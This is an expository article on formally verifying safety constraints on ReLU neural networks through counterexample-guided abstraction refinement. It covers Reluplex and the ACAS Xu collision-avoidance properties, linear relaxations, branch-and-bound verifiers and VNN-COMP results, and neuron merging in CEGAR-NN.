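# Checking safety constraints on neural networks by refining approximations from counterexamples

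## What it means to check a constraint on a neural network

Neural network verification uses algorithms to prove that a trained network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. It is needed mostly where a single wrong output could do serious harm, such as in autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and aircraft control. Exact proofs require rapidly more computation as networks grow, so researchers borrow a method used to check chips and software. They replace the network with a simpler model that allows everything the real network can do and possibly more, then try to prove the constraint on that model. They refine the model only when it violates the constraint in a way the real network does not. Whether this works depends largely on the kind of constraint, but covering infinitely many inputs is not in itself an obstacle.

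### The verification query

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. Most of the exact theory concerns the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ its table of weights and bᵢ its list of biases, then vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), though the last layer often omits the ReLU. Verification starts after training and treats the weights and biases as constants.

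Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, three hidden nodes and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs.

A verification query consists of a network, a region of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The task is to determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe both the region and the forbidden outputs with linear inequalities. In a realistic case, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In one of their queries, the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more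 than 60 feet per second, while the advised aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. An output is forbidden if its score for the advice "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500.

If the answer is yes, the verifier returns an input, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it. If the answer is no, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the constraint, because a premise entails a conclusion exactly when the premise and the negated conclusion cannot both be true. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) uses this standard fact of logic throughout. For a network constraint, the premise is "x lies in the region and y is the network's output on x", and the conclusion is "y is allowed".

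Testing can refute a constraint by finding one bad input, but it cannot prove that the constraint holds, because even ten million passing tests leave almost all of a continuous region unchecked. A passing test doesn't guarantee that nearby inputs are safe either, since networks can react wrongly to very slight changes in their input, as Katz and colleagues point out. Proofs are also limited, because they cover only the specified region and outputs, and they treat the network as a function on the real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds its arithmetic.

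### Approximate, check, refine

The method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), is borrowed from model checking, which exhaustively checks a finite-state system, such as a chip design, against a specification. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues gave it its name and general form in 2000 in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, though they credit Robert Kurshan with an earlier and coarser version. Because the number of states grows rapidly with the number of variables, they put states into groups and treated each group as a single state. The grouped model can move from group A to group B whenever some member of A can move to some member of B. It therefore has every behaviour of the original and usually some extra ones, which makes it an over-approximation.

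The loop then runs as follows.

1. Build an over-approximation of the system.
2. Check the constraint on it. If the constraint holds there, stop: it holds for the real system too.
3. If it fails, take the counterexample and test it on the real system. If the violation is real, report it and stop.
4. If the violation occurs only in the approximation, the counterexample is spurious. Refine the approximation so that this counterexample disappears, and go back to step 2.

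Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and an abstraction that merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The constraint that the light always comes back to red holds for the real light but fails for the merged model, because the step from green to yellow has become a step from "go" to "go", which the model can repeat forever. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes the false alarm. Their program also found a previously unnoticed bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor with roughly 500 registers, after only three refinements. Two other model checkers had failed to verify the processor.

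The same loop works on the maximum network. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the constraint forbids outputs of 1.2 or more. Since x₂ is never negative here, the output is a + x₂, where a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A first over-approximation ignores how a depends on the inputs and keeps only its range, from 0 to 1. This allows x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a = 1, which gives an output of 2. The real network returns 1 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious. The first refinement adds the bound a ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which holds everywhere in the region. The largest possible output falls to 1.5, at the same input, so this counterexample is also spurious. The second refinement splits the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The output is x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise. Neither exceeds 1, which proves the constraint.

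Two conditions carry the method. Every approximation along the way must remain an over-approximation, and every refinement must make progress.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. Over-approximation makes a verifier sound because the approximate model allows everything the network can do, so if the model never reaches a forbidden output, the network cannot reach one either. An under-approximation leaves out some of the network's behavior and can therefore miss violations. Katz and colleagues describe one that slightly narrows the range of a variable to make the problem easier. Any violation found this way is real, but finding none does not prove that the original network is safe.

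A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. Clarke and colleagues' method for chips is complete because each refinement splits a group of states, every group contains at least one state, and the number of states is finite. At worst, the loop ends with the original system. This argument doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their inputs are real numbers and a procedure that removed one spurious input at a time could run forever. But a ReLU network has a finite number of activation patterns. Each ReLU is either active (passing its value through) or inactive (returning zero), so n ReLUs allow at most 2ⁿ patterns, and within any one pattern the whole network is linear. A procedure that keeps fixing more ReLUs as active or inactive must therefore finish. Katz and colleagues prove their method complete by splitting on every ReLU until none is undecided, then solving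 each remaining linear problem with the simplex algorithm, the classic procedure for systems of linear inequalities.

A verifier can be sound without being complete. One that approximates the network once and never refines the approximation is still sound, but it leaves some queries unanswered.

### How hard the exact question is

Checking all 2ⁿ patterns is impractical for a network with even a few hundred ReLUs, and probably no method can answer every verification query quickly, because the verification query for ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

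Katz and colleagues claimed this result in 2017. The claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange found and repaired. To show that the problem lies in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a violating input and ran the network on it, but they did not limit how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guessed whether each ReLU is active or inactive. This leaves a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and solving it also gives a violating input of manageable size.

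To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, both papers translate 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the clauses, and the query is whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. Because inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, the network needs an extra component to restrict them to 0 or 1. The component in the 2017 proof also accepts every value in between, so Sälzer and Lange replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

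Checking a constraint remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero, one positive). It is no longer hard when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the activations, so they are the natural thing to approximate.

All this concerns finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which Bollig classes as coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any format unless NP equals coNP, which few computer scientists expect. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out methods that do well on the networks people actually build.

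### Infinitely many inputs, one formula

"For all inputs in this box" covers infinitely many inputs, and it is tempting to conclude that such a constraint is an infinite list of requirements. For a fixed ReLU network it is one finite formula. Bollig gives the translation. A node with weighted sum z and output y becomes

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z)

together with the linear equation that defines z. Join these conditions for all the nodes, add the inequalities for the input region and for the forbidden outputs, and the result is true for some choice of values exactly when the network violates the constraint. The infinity has gone into the variables, which range over the real numbers as they do in any school equation. The formula grows only polynomially with the network. It belongs to linear real arithmetic, the logic of sums, constant multiples and comparisons of real numbers, and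 an algorithm exists that decides every formula of that logic.

A *finitely encoded property* is one whose violation by a fixed network can be written as a single finite formula of linear real arithmetic, even if the property covers infinitely many inputs. Such properties can also be hyperproperties, which compare multiple runs of the network. For example, checking fairness between two loan applicants who differ only in gender compares two runs, so the formula contains two copies of the network.

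A constraint that can be written as a finite formula can still be hard to check with the refinement loop. Bollig also encodes the requirement that a network can produce every possible output. A network violates this requirement if there is an output that no input produces, and running the network once can't confirm that. Step 3 of the loop, which normally takes little computation, then becomes a verification problem of its own.

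### What falls outside

A property can fail to be finitely encoded for several unrelated reasons, the mildest of which is the activation function. Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, still yield a finite formula, but it contains exponentials. Bollig shows that deciding the formulas of a class of networks that includes both is equivalent to deciding the arithmetic of the real numbers with exponentiation, a problem that Alfred Tarski posed and that remains open.

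Constraints over time pose a more serious problem, because a network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly and each output affects the next input. A formula for k steps needs k copies of the network. Program verifiers do the same when they unwind a loop, and Rümmer's two-fold unwinding of a small program matches exactly those executions that go round the loop twice. However, no fixed k is enough for a constraint that must hold at every future moment.

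Constraints over time come in two kinds. A *safety property* is one that a finite run can violate. For example, a collision at step 40 violates a rule against collisions, whatever happens next. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen, and no finite run can violate it because the event may still happen later. The everyday word "safe" doesn't distinguish the two. A spacecraft that hovers forever near its station satisfies the safety property of never colliding but violates the liveness property of eventually docking. A query about one evaluation of a network is a safety property in this technical sense, because a run of a single step can violate it.

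The traffic light's return to red is a liveness property, and Clarke and colleagues can check it because the system is finite. A light that never returned to red would eventually repeat a state, so the violation takes the form of a loop that can be written down and tested. They also show that going round an abstract loop as many times as there are states in its smallest group is enough to tell whether the loop is real. A spacecraft whose position is a list of real numbers may never repeat a state, so a violation may have no finite description.

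Repairing a network also falls outside this definition, because the network is no longer fixed. The weights become unknowns, as are the values they multiply, so the formula is no longer linear. The task becomes finding weights for which every input satisfies the constraint, and a counterexample to one candidate network does not settle whether another would satisfy it.

If a probabilistic constraint allows a model to fail on at most one input in a million, finding a single bad input does not show that the model violates it. A checker has to measure the probability of a bad input under the input distribution, and it cannot do this with a formula that only asserts that a bad input exists.

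A requirement may have no formal statement. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier that should recognise dogs. A verifier would need a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels show a dog, but anyone who had that definition could use it to classify images and would hardly need the network.

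## Collision-avoidance networks: splitting activations only when needed

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues checked are early prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn to avoid other aircraft. An earlier version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which is not enough to prove a network safe.

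The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). The system's other five measurements are the inputs to each network: the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ at which the intruder lies, the angle ψ between the two headings, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and produces five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

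Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third says that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As constraints on the inputs, with angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, this becomes

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

A ψ just below π means the aircraft fly in nearly opposite directions. An output is forbidden if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, a condition expressed by four linear inequalities.

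The eighth property covers aircraft that are far from losing vertical separation, when the previous advice was "weak left". The network must then advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The constraints are

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

An output is forbidden if any of the other three scores is lower than both permitted ones. The forbidden set therefore has three pieces, one for each of those scores, and a verifier can check the property with three queries, each made of linear inequalities. Both properties have finite encodings.

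### Repair first, split later

Splitting every ReLU into its active and inactive cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ linear problems for one of these networks. Reluplex, the algorithm in Katz and colleagues' paper, postpones the splits and often avoids them. It extends the simplex algorithm, which starts from trial values that may violate some of the conditions and fixes the violations one at a time, though each fix can cause a new violation. Simplex stops when all conditions hold. It also stops when a variable is out of range and no other variable can change to bring it back, which proves that there is no solution.

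Reluplex gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. For example, Reluplex can use these variables to check whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1 in the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

1. All values start at 0. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
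2. The two ReLU outputs no longer add up to y, so it raises the first one to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has input 0 and output 0.5, which is impossible for a real ReLU. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5 as well.
5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, as it should be.

Every condition now holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without splitting either ReLU.

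Sometimes the repairs repeat in a cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits it only when its count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. This limit also ensures that the process ends.

Two additions reduce the number of splits further. Reluplex uses the linear equations to narrow the range of each variable, and if the range of a ReLU's input is entirely positive or entirely negative, that ReLU needs no split. After splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, this often settled the rest. Reluplex also traces contradictions to their source. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once, without trying their other cases.

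In CEGAR terms, the over-approximation consists of the linear equations and the ranges, without the requirement that each ReLU's two variables agree. Values that satisfy the approximation but include a disagreeing pair are a spurious counterexample. Repairing a pair only moves to a different candidate within the same approximation. Narrowing the ranges and splitting ReLUs refine the approximation itself.

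### Results in 2017

Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries about whether a single output could reach a given value. With a limit of four hours per query, two of the solvers answered no queries and another two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

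The ten properties were much harder. Reluplex proved the third property on all 42 networks to which it applies, in just under eight hours in total. The first property, that "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow, took almost 110 hours and more than 1.5 million splits. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the seventh property, which rules out strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers nearly the whole input space of one network.

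The eighth property was false. After about 11 hours, Reluplex returned an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The search never nested more than 69 splits, far fewer than the network's 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex also refuted the second property, that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score for a distant and slow intruder, on 35 of the 36 networks the property covers. Here the property was at fault, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report is acceptable. A verifier checks the constraint as written, so a violation can also be evidence that the constraint is wrong.

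The proof that Reluplex is sound assumes exact arithmetic, but the implementation that produced these results used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. The implementation measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

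Most later verifiers use a tighter over-approximation. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is already linear over the whole range. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is undecided, and the verifier replaces it with three inequalities:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The boundary of the last inequality is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the inequalities form the linear relaxation of the ReLU. They enclose a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU, so the relaxation is an over-approximation.

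Consider y = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, with the constraint that y is at most 0.5. The true output is always 0, because doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. Write a for ReLU(x) and b for ReLU(2x). The relaxation gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ 2x, so

y = 2a − b ≤ x + 1 − max(0, 2x)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1, at x = 0, so the relaxation cannot prove the constraint. The relaxation allows a = 0.5 and b = 0 at x = 0, but the real network returns 0 there, so this counterexample is spurious. The error arises because the relaxation approximates the two ReLUs separately, although their inputs always have the same sign.

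One split on the sign of x removes it. If x is at least 0, then 2x is too, so a = x and b = 2x, which gives y = 0. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs return 0 and y is again 0. The largest output is therefore 0, which proves the constraint. Splitting on the first ReLU also determined whether the second was active.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies the same procedure to large networks. The verifier computes a bound for the current region and discards the region if the bound proves that the constraint holds there. Otherwise, it splits an undecided ReLU and checks each half. Branch and bound keeps all the network's neurons, unlike methods that merge neurons to make a smaller network.

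The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its developers' description. To compute a bound quickly, the verifier uses a single lower line for each undecided ReLU, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. It starts at the output and replaces the ReLUs with upper or lower lines, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. The worst value of this function on a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range is worse. A graphics processor can do these calculations for thousands of regions at once.

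The slope affects how tight the bound is. In the example above, the bound becomes y ≤ x + 1 − 2αx. Its largest value is 2 when α = 0 or α = 1, but only 1 when α = ½, the same as with the full triangle. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bound, and the β part of the method includes the conditions from earlier splits in the calculation. For smaller networks, it can also use an exact optimiser.

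NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, represents whether each neuron is active or inactive as a true-or-false variable. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver proposes combinations of these values, and NeuralSAT uses bounds on the network to identify the impossible ones. It records each impossible combination as a conflict clause so that the search does not try it again. These clauses can sometimes help with later queries.

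Both approaches are still guaranteed to terminate for ReLU networks if the verifier exactly solves the linear problem left after the last split. A loose bound on that problem could still be inconclusive.

A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs instead of the ReLUs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Input splitting suits ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

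### Letting a counterexample choose the split

The branch-and-bound procedure described so far refines when a bound is inconclusive, without using a particular counterexample. It ranks the undecided ReLUs by a general measure, the simplest being the width of a ReLU's input range. A common rule called BaBSR estimates how much a split would improve the bound over the whole region. Another, FSB, tries several splits and keeps the best, which takes more computation per split. CEGAR in its original form uses more information, because the spurious counterexample shows where the approximation is wrong.

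Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, a paper from March 2026, bring that information into α,β-CROWN. Let m(x) be the margin by which the network satisfies the constraint at input x, so that the constraint holds if m(x) is positive everywhere. The verifier has already computed a linear lower bound, m(x) ≥ w·x + c. If this bound can fall to zero or below, the method takes the input x* at which it is lowest. For each coordinate k,

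x*ₖ = lₖ if wₖ ≥ 0, and x*ₖ = uₖ if wₖ < 0

where lₖ and uₖ are the ends of that input's range. This costs almost nothing, since w is a by-product of the bound. The verifier then tests x* on the real network. If x* is spurious, the verifier asks which ReLUs made it look like a violation.

Each undecided ReLU's score is the size of its coefficient in the bound times the gap between its upper line and its true value at x*. The coefficient's size measures how strongly the ReLU affects the result. ReLUs for which the bound uses the lower line score zero, because α,β-CROWN can improve that line by changing its slope. The ends of the range fix the upper line, and only a split can tighten it.

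Li and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that affect the output equally. Neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split A. But at the spurious counterexample, the upper line is 1 too high for A, whose input is 8, and 2 too high for B, whose input is 0, so splitting B removes twice as much error.

The shortcut for finding x* does not always help, because it always returns a corner of the input box. In the one-input example above, the corners are x = −1 and x = 1, where the upper line touches the ReLU and the gap is zero. Every score is then zero, even though the full relaxation has its worst point at x = 0. This is less of a problem with many inputs, because the corner that is worst for the output is usually not an extreme point for every neuron.

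The measured gains are mixed. Li and colleagues tested their method, DRG-BaB, on networks that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) and handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Network | Mean branches, BaBSR | Mean branches, DRG-BaB | Mean branches, FSB | Mean seconds, BaBSR | Mean seconds, DRG-BaB | Mean seconds, FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
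| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

On average, DRG-BaB was about 28% faster than BaBSR on the Deep and Base networks, but slower on the other two. FSB had the lowest average time on three of the four networks. The averages depend heavily on a few difficult queries. On the Wide network, DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, but a few very large searches raised its average above BaBSR's. Most queries were easy for every method. On the Deep network, for example, the median number of branches was 1 for BaBSR and 0 for DRG-BaB.

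It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the counterexample itself. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at x*, the average number of branches on the Deep network rose only from 8 to 11, still far below BaBSR's 1,699. On the Wide network it rose from 52,884 to 79,847, so the counterexample helped there, although BaBSR needed fewer branches than either version. Ignoring the lower lines made a bigger difference. On the Base network, the version that counted both lines averaged 43,855 branches on the queries that both versions solved, against 578 for the version that counted only the upper lines.

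This method splits a ReLU when the bound is inconclusive, and it uses the counterexample only to choose which one. The split makes that ReLU exact at x*, but errors from the others may still leave the bound below zero there, so the counterexample may remain. A better counterexample can shorten the search, but completeness doesn't depend on it, since the search would end with any rule for choosing among the undecided ReLUs. Reluplex used candidate solutions in a similar way in 2017, splitting only the ReLUs whose constraints the candidates repeatedly violated.

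### What verifiers can handle now

The main comparison of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the seventh, held in Lisbon in July 2026. The figures here are from the sixth, held in July 2025.

Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 25 benchmarks, or sets of queries, with 16 in the regular track and 9 in an extended track for benchmarks that fewer teams had voted to include. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

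α,β-CROWN won, with NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 queries correctly, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. NeuralSAT answered 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on the same design, branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. It now has 186 queries, because the organisers apply each of the first four properties to all 45 networks. A tool has 116 seconds for each query. Some of these queries originally took days, and others never finished.

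The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. VGG-16 was in the extended track, and its queries ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so its inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can prove constraints on networks of that size in general. The regular track included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the proposers had removed queries about them that a simple bound could settle. α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 16 regular benchmarks under one of the two scoring methods, so it must have answered some queries on each correctly, though a correct answer can be a counterexample rather than a proof. The regular queries include 1,080 on text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which tilts the total counts towards small networks.

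The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One of the 2025 benchmarks, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. The size of the input region also matters. Even a very large network may need few splits if the region is small enough to leave few ReLUs undecided, while a wide region can make a network with 300 ReLUs difficult.

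The organisers counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox, five from NeuralSAT, two from CORA and none from α,β-CROWN. SobolBox samples inputs and doesn't attempt a proof, so its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. The errors from NeuralSAT and CORA are more troubling because those tools are supposed to prove what they report. The counts also depend on how strictly the organisers judge a counterexample. Because of rounding, some inputs violated a constraint on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth, the counts rose to 437 for SobolBox, 20 for CORA, 19 for NNV, 17 for NeuralSAT and two for PyRAT, while α,β-CROWN still had none.

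Even that record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct answer to most queries is unknown, and the organisers could detect a false "holds" only if another tool found a valid counterexample. A bare "holds", unlike a counterexample, gives them nothing to check, so Kaulen and colleagues set a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a constraint holds.

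## The same networks made smaller: merging neurons and separating them again

The verifiers described so far keep every neuron and approximate what it computes. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) presents CEGAR-NN, a method that makes the network itself smaller. It merges neurons and passes the smaller network to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, CEGAR-NN separates some of the neurons again. This is close to the loop that Clarke and colleagues designed for chips, but it groups neurons instead of states.

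CEGAR-NN assumes that the network has a single output y and that the forbidden values are those above a constant c. Adding a few neurons puts many other constraints into this form. For example, if the forbidden outputs are those with y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃, the added neurons can compute y = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃), which is above c = 0 for exactly those outputs. A smaller network is an over-approximation if its output y is at least as high as the original network's on every allowed input.

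### Sorting the neurons

Merging two arbitrary neurons could raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others. CEGAR-NN prevents this by sorting the hidden neurons first.

1. It splits each neuron into two copies. One keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
2. Working backwards from the output, it splits each copy again. One new copy keeps the connections to neurons that push the output up, and the other keeps the connections to neurons that push it down.

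Increasing the value of any resulting copy either never lowers the output (a "raising" neuron) or never raises it (a "lowering" neuron). All the copies keep the original neuron's incoming connections, so they have the same value as the original, and the network still computes the same function.

The maximum network from the first section, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), needs no copies because its first two neurons are raising and its third is lowering. Deeper networks usually need copies, which at worst quadruple the number of hidden neurons, from 300 to 1,200 for an ACAS Xu network.

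### Why merging can only raise the output

CEGAR-NN can now merge any two neurons in the same layer and class. It adds their outgoing weights. For each incoming connection, it takes the larger of the two weights if the neurons are raising and the smaller if they are lowering.

Suppose the two neurons are raising and have values v₁ and v₂. Their inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so larger incoming weights cannot lower the weighted sum, and the merged neuron's value v̄ is at least as large as both v₁ and v₂. Let a and b be their outgoing weights to some neuron in the next layer. If both are positive, the merged neuron contributes (a + b)v̄, which is at least av₁ + bv₂. If both are negative, it contributes no more than the original two did, but those connections lead only to lowering neurons, so the output still rises or stays the same. The same argument works for lowering neurons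 with the inequalities reversed.

The argument also holds only if the values in the input layer are non-negative. If an input can be negative, its range has to be shifted to start at zero and the biases adjusted to compensate.

Elboher and colleagues give an example with two non-negative inputs and three raising neurons:

v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

The outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8, and that of v₃ is 4. Merging v₁ and v₂ gives

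y = 8ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂)

and merging v₃ as well leaves a single neuron:

y = 12ReLU(4x₁ − x₂)

On the input (1, 0), the single-neuron network returns 48. The original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2 on this input, so the original output is below 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40. If the constraint forbids outputs above 40, (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample.

### Separating neurons again

To choose which neuron to separate, CEGAR-NN compares each original neuron with the merged one that replaced it. For each incoming connection, it multiplies the change in the weight by the change in the neuron's value at the counterexample. The largest product is the neuron's score.

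In the example, the merged neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1 and a value of 4. The first weight and the value of v₁ are both 1, so each differs from the merged neuron's by 3, and the score of v₁ is 3 × 3 = 9. The score of v₂ is 0 because its weights and value are the same as the merged neuron's. The score of v₃ is 2 × 2 = 4. CEGAR-NN therefore separates v₁ and leaves v₂ and v₃ merged.

This score doesn't include outgoing weights, so the highest-scoring separation isn't always the most useful. Separating v₁ lowers the output at (1, 0) by three times v₁'s outgoing weight, while separating v₃ would lower it by 8. If that weight were 1, separating v₃ would be better. One separation may also fail to remove the counterexample, in which case CEGAR-NN needs several.

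The loop must end if the verifier is guaranteed to finish on each network it checks. CEGAR-NN merges neurons only at the start and then only separates them, and the number of neurons is finite. At worst it restores the whole sorted network, which computes the same function as the original, so any counterexample found there is real.

In the worst case, the method is slower than verifying the original network directly. The sorted network can have four times as many hidden neurons as the original, and the verifier reaches it only after failing on a series of smaller ones. The copies of a neuron are also always active or inactive together, but a verifier that isn't given this constraint may split into cases on each copy separately.

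### The first experiments

Elboher and colleagues combined CEGAR-NN with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. They tried two ways of choosing the first approximation. One merges as many neurons as possible, leaving at most four in each hidden layer. The other stops merging once the merged network violates the constraint on any of a set of sample inputs. To their surprise, merging as much as possible was almost always faster, perhaps because Marabou checks such small networks very quickly.

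Using that setting, they ran 90 queries about whether the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant, with a limit of 20 hours each. CEGAR-NN solved 58 and plain Marabou solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds for CEGAR-NN and 63,671 seconds for Marabou. Yet the networks on which CEGAR-NN reached its answers averaged 385 neurons, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original. Elboher and colleagues presume that these networks were still easier to check because many of the original neurons remained merged.

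The second experiment used 900 robustness queries to check whether the advice can change when each input changes by up to 0.1. On the 805 queries that both CEGAR-NN and plain Marabou solved, the median time was 0.026 seconds with merging and 15.07 seconds without. CEGAR-NN's final networks averaged 104 neurons. But plain Marabou solved 893 queries, 88 more than CEGAR-NN. Elboher and colleagues took the small final networks as evidence that many neurons are unnecessary for verification.

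Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later cast doubt on that conclusion in *CLEVEREST*. They reran both sets of queries and found that the constraint holds in all 90 of the first set, while almost all of the 900 robustness constraints are false. If bad inputs are common, even a very crude network is likely to produce one that is also bad for the real network, so finding one is weak evidence about whether the missing neurons matter.

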